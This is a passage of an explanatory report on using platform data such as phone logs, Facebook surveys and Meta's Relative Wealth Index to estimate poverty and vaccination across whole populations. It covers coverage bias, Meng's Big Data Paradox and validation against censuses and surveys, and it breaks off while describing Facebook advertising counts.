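# Inferring population outcomes from platform usage data: who is missing, what errors follow, and when correlations are not causes

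## How data from some people come to stand for everyone

Platform usage data are records of how people use a digital service, device or network, which the operator collects for its own purposes, such as billing calls or selling advertisements. Companies, governments and researchers also use these records to estimate things about whole populations. With a phone company's logs, they can roughly estimate how poor a district is or how its residents move about. Search queries have helped forecast influenza, and counts of active computers contribute to estimates of how many people in a country use AI. The target population is everyone an analyst wants to describe, whether or not they use the platform. The people in the data are usually a non-random subset of that population.

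Platform data are appealing because the conventional alternatives are slow and expensive. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, puts the typical cost of one Demographic and Health Survey, a standard household survey in poorer countries, at $1.5 to 2 million. It also cites a 2015 World Bank assessment that found censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries. A phone operator's logs already exist and grow by the hour. But they describe only the operator's customers, so the accuracy of estimates for the whole population depends on how much those customers differ from everyone else.

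### Who gets into the data

Several filters determine who appears in a platform's data, starting with device ownership. 王 (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a Xinhua news agency report on new figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reported that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. The share is above 95% in high-income countries and 57% in low-income ones. People may also go online with a phone they don't own, such as a parent's, as ITU notes in *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025). The platform's log then shows several people as one customer.

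People also need a signal, but this requirement excludes few of them, since about 97% live within reach of at least a 3G network. Far more people have a signal but don't use it. The mobile industry's trade body, GSMA (2025), found that 58% of the world's population used mobile internet on their own device, while another 38% had coverage but did not. The gap is wider in Africa, where TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that 9% of people had no coverage in 2024 and 64% had coverage but didn't use it. A map of cell towers is therefore a poor guide to who is online. Counting every kind of connection, ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world, now use the internet, but the rate ranges from 93% in high-income countries to 32% in low-income ones.

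GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) describes the people who drop out at these stages as more likely to be poorer, less educated, rural, disabled and female. The gender gap is 12% across low- and middle-income countries and about twice that in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, according to TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026). This is a problem because poverty, schooling and rural isolation are often what analysts want to measure.

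Then a person has to choose this particular platform. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) estimate that Facebook's active users in 2021 amounted to 87% of adults in the United States and 40% in India. Men made up 76% of those users in India, while women made up 56% in the United States. So one company's data can overrepresent men in one country and women in another, and a correction that works in one may make estimates worse in the other.

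The remaining filters are harder to see from outside. A person has to use the service enough to meet the operator's threshold for an active user. They also have to agree to share some kinds of data, such as precise location. Even then, the operator may leave out dormant accounts, suspected duplicates, or areas with so few users that publishing a figure would endanger their privacy.

In Papua New Guinea, several filters exclude people from phone data at once. *Improved targeting for mobile phone surveys* (Himelein and McPherson) describes a World Bank survey that called random customers of Digicel, the dominant operator, in June 2020. Only 34% of adults aged 15 to 49 owned a phone. Of the 3,115 households that took part, 10% came from the poorest 40% of the national wealth distribution and 48% from the richest 20%. When interviewers called back that December, they could not reach about two-thirds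 of the first respondents. The country disconnects SIM cards not registered with valid identification within six months, and people in poor and remote places replace their cards often. The survey did not analyze phone logs, but the same operator's logs would be missing the same people.

### Two ways to use the records

Analysts do two different things with such data. The simpler one is to count users and scale up. If a phone company sees 6,000 customers in a district and believes that 60% of residents are customers, it can estimate the population at 10,000. But if the true share is 40%, the population is 15,000 and the estimate is a third too low. The fraction of the target population that appears in the data is called coverage. Coverage bias is the error that arises because coverage differs between groups or places, for example when the company applies one national figure to both rich and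 poor districts.

The other approach uses a statistical model. The analyst starts with places or people for which a survey has already measured the outcome, such as household wealth. These measurements are the labels. For the same places or people, the analyst computes features, which are input variables drawn from usage records, such as how many calls people make, how late at night, and to how many different numbers. The analyst fits the model to find which combinations of features go with which labels, then uses it to predict the outcome where no survey has measured it. Each feature acts as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one of interest.

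The Papua New Guinea team did a rough version of this by hand. For the second round, it looked for customers who never sent texts, only received calls, or got most of their credit from other people, guessing that they were poorer. The share of households from the poorest 40% rose from 10% to over 15%, and the share from the richest 20% fell below 40%, even though many first-round households were still in the sample. These proxies helped the team reach poorer customers, but not people without a phone.

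Missing people affect a model differently from a count. If the labels come from a survey of everyone, a model of places can learn that villages with few devices are usually poor, so the absence of devices helps it predict wealth. Meta's wealth map, for example, uses device counts as features. The model fails when the link between usage and wealth differs between the training places and the new ones.

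A model that scores individuals from their phone data can't score people who have no phone. When the score decides who gets a benefit, the relevant measure is exclusion error, the share of eligible people who are left out. Suppose 1,000 families qualify for a payment, 300 of them have no phone, and the model wrongly rejects 200 of the other 700. The exclusion error is 50%, but it would appear to be 29% if measured only among phone owners.

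Either way, the only real check is to compare the estimates with ground truth, independent measurements of the outcome that usually come from a census or a representative survey. Tan and colleagues regard the new sources as complements to conventional poverty statistics, not replacements. That seems right, if only because researchers need the surveys to train and test their models.

### How large the error is

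When an analyst takes the average among users as the average for everyone, a short identity gives the error:

user mean − population mean = (1 − coverage) × (user mean − non-user mean)

The population mean is an average of the user and non-user means, weighted by each group's share of the population. The user mean therefore differs from the population mean by the non-user share times the gap between the two groups' means. Suppose a platform covers 60% of a population, and users average 50 on a wealth score while non-users average 20. The population mean is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, so the user mean is too high by 12, which is 0.4 × 30.

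The error is small if nearly everyone uses the platform or if non-users are much like users. At 90% coverage, the same gap of 30 would cause an error of only 3. The platform's data cannot reveal the size of the error because they do not include the non-user mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, coverage and the share among users still set limits on the population share. If half of users have some trait and coverage is 60%, the population share is between 30% (no non-user has it) and 70% (all of them do). Narrowing this wide range requires either outside data or an assumption about non-users.

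Growth in the platform causes a further problem. If coverage in the example rises from 60% to 80%, and the new users still score 20 as they did before joining, the user mean falls from 50 to 42.5. A chart of the platform's data would show a sharp decline even though nobody has become poorer.

### Why more data do not cure it

It is tempting to think that errors of this kind wash out when the dataset is big enough. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why they do not. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of a sample average as a product of three factors:

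error = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people vary. The most important factor is r, the correlation across the whole population between the outcome and being in the data. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero if being in the data has nothing to do with the outcome, and positive if people with high values are more likely to be included.

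Let R be 1 for each person the dataset records and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be a person's outcome. The average outcome among recorded people is the population average of R × Y divided by f, where f = n/N is the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and Y multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n). The derivation requires the recorded values to be true but makes no assumptions about how the data came about. The result is the coverage identity again, with f as the coverage.

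A large online survey might have 250,000 respondents among 255 million American adults and measure a trait that 60% of adults have. The middle factor is then the square root of 1,019, about 32, and the standard deviation of the yes-or-no trait is √(0.6 × 0.4), about 0.49. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 32 × 0.49, or roughly 8 percentage points, so the survey estimate is 68% instead of 60%. That error is some forty times the usual margin of error for a random sample of 250,000, which is about 0.2 points. A random sample of about 40 people would typically have been as accurate.

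Here, a correlation of 0.005 between responding and having the trait means that 68% of respondents have it, compared with 60% of everyone else, which is an unsurprising difference. The correlation is so small because the sample includes only a tiny share of the population. True random sampling keeps the correlation far smaller, at around one over the square root of the population size, or about 0.00006 in this case.

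Suppose the survey now collects a million responses. If the extra people come through the same filters, 68% of them will have the trait too. The error stays at 8 points, while the margin of error shrinks by half. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Using surveys from before the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses, about 1% of eligible voters, gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

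Covering a large share of the population does help. A dataset that includes 80% of people has a middle factor of 0.5. Even with a correlation of 0.05, ten times larger than before, its error for the same trait would be 1.2 points, as good as a random sample of 1,600. This favours a phone company that serves most of a country over an app with millions of users in a country of hundreds of millions.

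### A test against vaccination counts

Researchers usually can't compute the correlation because they don't know the true average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled a national count of doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. The largest was the Delphi-Facebook survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook. Each day Facebook invited a random sample of its active users to answer questions, including whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey used the platform to find respondents, so it did not collect passive usage data as defined above. Even so, it is the best-documented test of how a platform's users can mislead about a population.

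| Survey | Average size | How it found people | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in the Facebook news feed | 17 points (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households on the Census Bureau's address list | 14 points (11 to 17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Letters to sampled addresses; tablets and internet access for people without them | 4.2 points (1 to 7) |

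The ranges allow for a 5% error in the official count. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April 2021 the Delphi-Facebook estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The 95% confidence intervals from the small Axios–Ipsos poll contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because of who answered it. Facebook weighted the responses by age, gender and state, but not by education or race. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and Black and Asian adults appeared at about half their share of the population. In all three surveys, people without a four-year degree were less likely to have been vaccinated, so underrepresenting them pushed the estimate up. Weighting by education and race would have helped, but probably not enough.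 The Census Bureau weighted its survey by both, and its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May.

The coverage identity limits how much of the 17-point error the missing people can explain. If Facebook reached 87% of American adults, the missing 13% could account for at most 13 points, and only if every user had been vaccinated and no non-user had. At least 4 points must therefore have arisen among Facebook's own users, and probably far more. If the vaccination rate were 30 points higher among users than non-users, the missing 13% would explain only about 4 points. The rest would come from who chose to answer, and perhaps from what they answered. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, put the typical response rate for surveys on Facebook at about 2%.

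Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who were on the team that ran the survey, replied to an earlier draft of the *Nature* paper. They concede that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that they built it to detect changes and compare places, not to measure a national level, and that a steady bias does little harm to either task. They calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate equally well. The required size was almost 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, nearly the survey's worst date, and reached 15,000 or more in other weeks. Bradley and colleagues' own figures partly support this defence. The rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's, where 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.31 in March but 0.78 in May, after the states' vaccination rates had diverged.

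They also dispute that a rising data defect correlation means the data are getting worse, using a small model in which half of adults are keen on the vaccine and half are wary. The wary get vaccinated at half the rate of the keen and answer the survey a quarter as often. When 20% of the keen group have had a dose, the true national rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When 80% have, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, although neither group's response rate has changed.

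This argument supports the claim about the correlation but casts some doubt on the claim about trends. In the model, the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the real rise is 45, which is a fifth too steep. The real survey had a very similar error. In figures from Yang and colleagues, who extended the test, its estimate climbed from 21% to 77% between February and May 2021, while the official rate went from 16% to 62%. The survey got the direction and rough timing right but exaggerated the speed. Yang and colleagues judge it more favourably, with reason. Its median error was 0.7 points for the week-to-week change and 12.8 for the level, which made it as good as a random sample of about 10,000 people for estimating the change but only about 15 for estimating the level. A slope that is a fifth too steep would be good enough for spotting where uptake had stalled, but not for forecasting when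 a state would reach a target.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's formula assumes respondents' answers are true, when some unvaccinated people may have said they were vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, themselves included, so an unvaccinated person could say yes without lying. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as a possibility and have no experiment to settle it. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys that had no link to a platform with a benchmark vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. It found a median error of 9.8 points, with overestimates far more common than underestimates. So it would be unfair to blame Facebook for all of the American error.

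In India, the same Facebook survey did much worse. Yang and colleagues found that it overestimated first-dose uptake by 37 points on average between May and September 2021. Its roughly 25,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 2 people would. Even after weighting, 74% of respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults, and 75% lived in towns, compared with 31%. Weighting also failed to correct the balance of men and women, possibly because people share accounts or misstate their gender on their profiles. A survey of 2,700 people a week by the polling organisation CVoter was off by 14 points. Facebook's coverage in India is 40%, which leaves far more room for coverage bias than in the United States. But coverage alone would explain the error only if about 71% of users and 10% of non-users had been vaccinated, which is hard to believe.

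So we can't assume that passive usage data will be off by 17 or 37 points. A phone company can log a call without anyone accepting an invitation or answering a question truthfully, so two of the most likely sources of the survey's error are absent. Ownership, signal and choice of platform still determine who is in the log. And for most of the things people want to learn from such logs, like the wealth of a village, there is no equivalent of the CDC's count to check the estimate against afterwards.

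## Meta's wealth map built partly from Facebook connectivity data

The Relative Wealth Index is a free map from Facebook's owner, Meta. It divides low- and middle-income countries into cells 2.4 km across and estimates the average wealth of the people in each populated cell. A team from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, presented it in a 2021 preprint and published it in *PNAS* in 2022. Some of its most useful inputs are counts of the phones and cell towers that Facebook users connect with, so the index is a good test of how well a model can describe a whole population from data about part of it. Censuses and household surveys occasionally record how wealthy a village is, and researchers have used several of them to check the index.

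### From survey answers to a map

*Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) takes its labels from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), using the latest available survey from each of 56 countries. These cover 1,457,315 households in 66,819 villages and urban neighbourhoods. The surveys include 15 questions about a household's possessions and home, such as whether it has a refrigerator and what kind of roof it has. The survey programme combines the answers into one wealth score, weighting them to best capture how households in that country differ. The label for each village or neighbourhood is the average score of its households.

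These scores are relative to the country. A village with a score of +1 is better off than most places in its own country, but may be poorer than a village with the same score in a neighboring country. The team also published rough dollar estimates, derived from each country's average income and inequality, but advises more caution with them.

The team computed 112 features for each village. A hundred of them come from satellite images. A neural network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, which the team compressed into 100 that kept 97% of the variation. The other 12 are road density, built-up land, elevation, slope, rainfall, population, brightness at night and five counts from Facebook. The team then rescaled every feature by subtracting the country's mean and dividing by the country's standard deviation, so the device count for a cell shows whether it has many devices relative to the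 rest of its country.

To protect privacy, the DHS moves the published coordinates of its survey locations by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, which makes matching them to cells imprecise. The team therefore averaged the features over a block of four cells around each urban location and sixteen around each rural one. Each rural label is paired with features averaged over a square almost 10 km wide, although the cells on the finished map are a quarter of that width.

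The model is a set of gradient-boosted regression trees. Each tree splits villages into groups by a series of thresholds, such as whether night lights exceed some brightness, and gives each group a number. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up the numbers a village receives to predict its wealth.

Testing such a model is tricky because neighbouring places resemble each other. If a town spans two cells and one is in the training data, the model can match the other cell to it and repeat its label. Chi and colleagues tried three kinds of cross-validation, in which a model predicts labels that the researchers held back. In the first, they split each country's villages at random into five parts and held back one part at a time. In the second, they held back a whole country and trained the model on the other 55. In the third and strictest, they trained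 it on the cells nearest to a random point in a country and tested it on the most distant ones. The team regards this strictest test as the most appropriate. In it, the model explained 56% of the variance in village wealth, where 100% would be perfect and 0% no better than guessing the average everywhere. The more lenient tests gave up to 70%.

Finally, the team trained one model on all 56 countries and applied it to about 19 million cells in 135 countries. The model had no survey labels for 79 of these countries.

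### What the Facebook features measure

The five Facebook features are the numbers of cell towers, WiFi access points, mobile devices, Android devices and Apple devices in each map cell. Meta estimates them from Facebook usage data with unpublished methods. The tower count is therefore based on the towers Facebook users connected to, and may differ from the number in an operator's records.

These connectivity estimates are among the best predictors in the model. Five of the ten most important features concern connectivity, and models that used only satellite images did worse than models that used all the data. One reason is that the wealth label is based on 15 survey questions, including whether the household has a telephone, so phones and "wealth" are partly linked by construction.

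The device counts are also very uneven. The average cell has 217 devices, but the median is zero, while the median population is 73. At least half of the cells therefore have a device count of zero, so any difference in predicted wealth between them has to come from other features.

In their supplement, Chi and colleagues caution that these counts cover only what Facebook users connect with, and therefore "may not be representative of the full population". They also warn against treating the link between the counts and wealth as causal. These cautions describe the data fairly, but they leave open how much the people missing from the data affect the map.

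### Tests against censuses and other surveys

Cross-validation reuses the surveys that trained the model, so the team also compared the finished map with independent data.

| Independent data | Areas compared | Variance in wealth explained |
|---|---|---|
| Censuses from 15 countries, 27 million people | 979 districts | 72% across all districts; 86% on average within a country |
| Togo, government survey, 2018–19 | 922 cells | 76% |
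| | 260 cantons | 84% |
| Nigeria, government survey, 2018–19 | 2,446 cells | 50% |
| | 774 local government areas | 71% |
| Kenya, charity's survey, 2018 | 44 cells | 21% |

The map is more accurate for larger areas because averaging neighbouring cells partly cancels their errors. The 86% figure for census districts therefore gives little idea of the map's accuracy for a single cell.

The Kenyan test was much harder than the national ones, so its poor result does not necessarily mean that the map's errors were larger there. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, had surveyed every household in the villages where it worked. The villages lay in three small areas, and the predicted scores of the 44 cells varied only half as much as scores across Kenya. Suppose the map's errors have a variance of 0.04. If true wealth has a variance of 0.10, the map explains 60% of it. If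 true wealth has a variance of 0.05, the map explains only 20% with the same errors. Someone who wants to find the poorest villages in one poor county should expect a result closer to the Kenyan figure than to the national ones. GiveDirectly's poverty score also covers education and consumption, which may have lowered the agreement.

Togo, Nigeria and Kenya all had DHS surveys in the training data, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the map works in countries without labels. The census comparisons are slightly better evidence, because four of the 15 countries were not in the training data. The map explained 94% of the variance between districts in Nicaragua, 90% in Panama, 80% in Mexico and 54% in Venezuela. The average was 80%, compared with 89% in the other 11 countries. That is encouraging, but four Latin American countries are a small sample of the 79 without labels. Venezuela's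 census also dates from 2001, while most of the map's features date from 2018, so some of the disagreement there may reflect real change.

### What survey labels can repair

In many of these countries, most people don't use Facebook. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, a later study of 59 countries, found that the median share of people active on Facebook in a month was 33%. If Meta had estimated wealth by averaging over its users, it would have missed most people in the typical country.

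The survey labels solve much of the problem of low Facebook coverage, because DHS interviewers visit households whether or not anyone in them uses Facebook. If Facebook reached a third of people in every village, rich or poor, this would not bias the wealth estimates. Where poor people use Facebook less, the lack of devices helps the model identify poor areas.

But the model learns only the average link between usage and wealth. Imagine a country where Facebook adoption averages 40%, and where the surveys show this relationship:

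predicted wealth = 2 × (adoption − 0.40)

Two hypothetical districts of 10,000 residents each have the same true wealth score, 0. In the first, 60% of people use Facebook. In the second, 20% do, because most prefer a rival service. The model predicts +0.4 for the first district and −0.4 for the second, so an aid agency that relied on the map would favour the second even though it is no poorer. The two errors cancel, and the national average is correct. More survey interviews would not remove the errors unless the model also had data indicating where people use the rival service.

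In practice, the other features would reduce the gap, since the two districts probably look similar from above. If the model took half of its estimate from Facebook adoption and half from features that correctly showed equal wealth, the predictions would be +0.2 and −0.2. But the connectivity features rank so highly that the gap probably wouldn't vanish. The errors could also be concentrated in particular groups. If a linguistic minority favours the rival service, all of its districts will look too poor on the map. The districts of a minority that adopts Facebook unusually early will look too rich and may miss out on aid.

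Countries without surveys are a harder problem, because the model has to rely on the link between usage and wealth found in other countries. Rescaling the features within each country removes differences in overall adoption, but it still assumes that having one standard deviation more devices than average means much the same for wealth everywhere. That assumption may not hold in Liberia. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* reports that only 14% of Liberians were active on Facebook, yet most of the Facebook variables it tested had correlations of 0.7 or more with wealth there. It suggests that when so few people use Facebook, the variables may mostly indicate whether a place has any users at all. In a country where nearly every village has some users, the same variables would have to separate places with more users from places with fewer. Chi and colleagues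 found that a model from one country works best in neighbouring and similar countries, and that errors grow with distance from the nearest country with a survey. Tan and colleagues list transfer between regions as a persistent difficulty for the field.

Adoption also changes over time. Suppose Facebook use in the second district rises from 20% to 60% as people abandon the rival service. The old model, applied to the new data, would estimate that the district's wealth had risen from −0.4 to +0.4, though nobody there had become richer. Meta's published map is a single snapshot, so it avoids this mistake but also can't show whether a place is getting richer. Chi and colleagues recommend it for studying lasting differences in wealth, not changes in poverty.

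Changes in wealth are difficult to predict with other data as well. In the 59-country study, the models explained 75% of the variance in wealth levels across African villages, but only 4% of the variance in changes in village wealth. An earlier satellite study of Africa explained 35% of the variance in changes, about half of what it explained for levels.

### Shrinkage towards the average

A different error would remain even if everyone in the world used Facebook. When the features leave some doubt about a place's wealth, a model that minimises average error pulls its prediction towards the overall average. It therefore tends to underestimate both poverty in the poorest places and wealth in the richest.

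The size of the effect follows from the share of variance explained. Suppose a linear model is calibrated, meaning that places with a predicted score of −1 have a true average of −1, and so on for every other score. True wealth is then the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction. The covariance between prediction and truth therefore equals the variance of the predictions. If the model explains 56% of the variance, that is 0.56 times the variance of true wealth, so on average:

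predicted distance from the mean = 0.56 × true distance from the mean

Places whose true wealth is 2 standard deviations below the mean are predicted, on average, to be about 1.1 below. This is consistent with calibration because the places predicted at −1.1 do have an average true wealth of −1.1. They include places near that level, some much poorer ones and some richer ones.

Shrinkage matters most when someone applies a fixed poverty line. If wealth is normally distributed, about 16% of places lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. This model's predictions have a standard deviation 0.75 times as large (the square root of 0.56), so 9% of places would appear below the same line.

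Real models behave much as the formula implies. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained models on satellite images and DHS labels from 30 African countries, without Facebook data. The models explained about 75% of the variance, and a one-point difference in true wealth corresponded to a 0.79-point difference in the predictions. A programme that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to have raised it by about 8.

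The simplest way to correct this shrinkage is to subtract a constant from every prediction and divide by 0.79. This restores the right spread but magnifies the random errors. It also leaves the ranking of places unchanged, so it doesn't help an agency that only wants to find the poorest 20%. Pettersson and colleagues propose moving each prediction by an amount that depends on how many other predictions are close to it. For regional averages, this cut the typical error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 100-point scale. They also tried a training method that penalises errors at the extremes. It removed nearly all of the shrinkage, but the models then explained only 67–70% of the variance.

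### Errors between town and country

Uniform shrinkage keeps places in the same order, but the errors in real maps can change how towns rank against the countryside. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) examines maps of ten countries for such errors. Blumenstock also worked on Meta's index, but the maps in this study used only satellite images, so Facebook's coverage can't explain their errors.

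The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas, and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the correlation was clearly lower within urban areas, rural areas or both than for the country as a whole. Much of a national map's apparent accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns, which are usually richer, from rural areas.

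In all ten countries, the maps underestimated urban wealth and overestimated rural wealth on average, as expected from shrinkage. In a simulated aid programme for the poorest 20% of areas, the share going to rural areas was 1 to 5 percentage points too small in eight countries and 2 to 3 points too large in the Philippines and the United States. Wealth is less closely linked to urban living in those two countries, so a model that predicts more wealth where there are more buildings misses poor people in cities.

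Correcting one of these errors can therefore worsen the other. When Aiken and colleagues shifted the predictions to match the true urban and rural averages, the allocation improved in many countries but could get worse in the Philippines and the United States. The method also required reliable information on which areas were urban. It brought no significant improvement in most countries when they used urban labels predicted from the same satellite images.

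Meta's index probably shares some of this weakness. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that much of its accuracy comes from separating urban and rural places, though they found that it also picks up some differences within each. Aiken and colleagues suggest that phone and social media data might help detect those differences, because people in two neighbourhoods with similar roofs can own very different phones. But the device counts have the adoption problem described above, so adding them could introduce a new error even if it reduces this one.

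### The Indonesian test

Indonesia is a demanding test of the map because its training labels are so old. The DHS published fine-grained locations there only for its 2002–03 survey, so Chi and colleagues had to use that one. In *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data in Indonesia*, Sartirano, Kalimeri and colleagues (2023) compared the map with the 2020 round of SUSENAS, a large government household survey. They built a wealth score from 15 survey items, following the DHS method as closely as they could, and averaged both measures within each of 513 regencies (districts below the province level).

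The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.75, and still 0.70 in regions that the 2002–03 survey had not reached. That is a good result for labels that were 17 or 18 years old.

The researchers then imagined that the government had used the map to choose who receives the KPS, a social protection card for roughly the poorest 14% of households. They tried two rules:

| Rule for choosing regencies | Poorest regencies missed | Share of their population left out |
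|---|---|---|
| The 77 poorest | 50.65% | 55.66% |
| From the poorest upwards, until a set share of the population is covered | 40% | 32.82% |

The study's abstract reports an exclusion error of 32.82%. That rule left out 17.7 million people, which implies that about 54 million were eligible. That is a fifth of Indonesians, compared with 14% for the real programme, so the reported error probably describes a larger programme. A larger programme is easier to target because more of the eligible places lie well inside the cut-off.

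A map can rank regencies well overall and still miss many of the poorest. A rank correlation covers the whole list, so it rises when the map places Jakarta near the top or separates middling regencies from rich ones. A cash programme depends only on which regencies fall below a cutoff, and many lie close to it. If two measures followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.75, the poorest 15% on one would leave out about 42% of the poorest 15% on the other. The correlation therefore implies an exclusion error of roughly that size even when nothing unusual has gone wrong.

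The actual figure for the 77 poorest regencies was worse, at 51%. Sartirano and colleagues found that the main outliers were among the poorest regencies, where errors do the most damage. Some regencies that the map put among the poorest were in the wealthier half according to the survey. The differences were especially large in Papua, the poorest region in the survey, and in Kalimantan.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. The researchers chose which items to include in the survey score, and they note that small changes in such choices can alter the results considerably. The score measures possessions, while Indonesia selects recipients with a proxy for income, so it doesn't identify exactly the people the programme is for. A regency average also hides poor households in richer regencies. The 32.82% is best read as disagreement between two imperfect measures, not as the share of poor Indonesians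 who would have gone without money. The disagreement could come from old labels, uneven Facebook use, shrinkage or the survey score, and the test can't distinguish between these sources.

Chi and colleagues ran simulations for Togo and Nigeria that come closer to counting poor households. They simulated a programme that gave money to 25% of households by choosing the cells with the lowest predicted wealth, then checked each household's own score in the government surveys. The map classified 73% of households correctly in Togo and 79% in Nigeria. These figures overstate how well it finds poor households, because most households are not in the poorest quarter and are easy to classify. The programme has as many places as there are poor households, so for each poor household it misses, it wrongly includes another household. The accuracy figures therefore imply that it misses 54% of poor households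 in Togo and 42% in Nigeria (the exclusion error).

Even a perfect map of cells would make many such errors, since rich and poor households live near each other, so it is fairer to compare the map with a government's other options. Using survey averages for Togo's 40 prefectures would have given an exclusion error of 60%, and using averages for Nigeria's states would have given 50%. The map did modestly better than these coarse averages. Survey averages for small areas did slightly better than the map, but survey teams had visited fewer than half of Togo's cantons and only 14% of Nigeria's wards.

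### An ageing map and its surveys

Governments have used the index to make decisions. Nigeria used it to look for pockets of poverty when registering people for a COVID-19 cash programme. The programme was paying out about $25 million a month, according to *Micro-estimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022). Togo used the index alongside phone records.

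The map is still distributed in 2026 but seems to have changed little. Meta's *Relative Wealth Index* page offers it for nearly 100 countries and describes the same 56-country set of survey labels as the 2021 preprint. UNDP's *Relative Wealth Index (raster)*, a copy hosted by the United Nations Development Programme, covers 93 countries plus 11 that Meta added between 2021 and 2023, and gives 2021 as the year of the data. ICPAC, a climate centre in East Africa, provides the map for Ethiopia as an indicator of how well households could withstand floods and other hazards, and lists its maintenance frequency as "None". The documentation for DART Pipeline's *Relative wealth index* describes downloading the map as a static snapshot for climate and socioeconomic modelling.

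The map is dated 2021, but most of the features behind it are from 2018, and 32 of the 56 surveys took place before 2015. This is less of a problem for relative wealth than it might seem. In countries with more than one survey since 2000, the earlier survey typically explained 81% of the variance between districts in the later one. Training the model only on surveys from 2015 onwards also gave similar accuracy. But war, displacement or a new industry can change a district within a few years, and a fixed map would not show this.

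Updating the map would require new surveys, and their funding has become insecure. The United States had paid for the DHS programme for four decades. *Written evidence* to the British Parliament (Abdel Ghany, 2026) counts more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025. Early in 2025, the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that more than two dozen surveys stopped.

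The DHS Program has survived in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation has given $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Their contributions equal 18% of the cancelled contract's value, although other donors and some governments pay for individual surveys. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, and the programme had released six new datasets in the previous six months. It also continues to support its data archive and its repository of spatial data, which includes the survey locations researchers need to match labels to cells.

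Old labels remain available, so the existing map is unaffected, but the cuts make it harder to retrain the map and find its errors. The damage is also likely to be uneven. Mark Mather of PRB, a population research organisation, warned that if the programme breaks up into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries will continue while others drop out. Aid agencies would have the most use for a wealth map in the countries that drop out, where it would also be hardest to check. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and a United Nations task force plans to report on long-term arrangements in March 2027.

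## Facebook advertising counts as a measure of poverty among women and refugees

The Relative Wealth Index gives one score to everyone in a map cell, so it can't show whether women there are poorer than men, or refugees poorer than their neighbours. Some researchers use Facebook's advertising system to get finer detail. An advertiser describes an audience, such as women over 18 who live within 5 km of a town and use an iPhone. Facebook replies with an advertising audience estimate, the approximate number of its monthly active users who fit the description. Anyone can request these estimates without buying an advertisement. But data good enough for a district's average may be badly wrong about a group within it.

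### From counts to features

Fatehkia, Tingzon and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping socioeconomic indicators using social media advertising data*, used audience estimates to predict the average household wealth scores of villages and neighbourhoods in the DHS for the Philippines (2017) and India (2015–16). They requested the counts in 2019 for a circle around each survey location, with a radius of 2 to 10 km.

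They then turned the counts into shares. If a place has 5,000 Facebook users, of whom 400 use Apple's iOS and 3,000 connect by 4G, its shares are 8% for iOS and 60% for 4G. These shares describe only Facebook users, so the team added Facebook adoption, the number of users divided by the estimated population.

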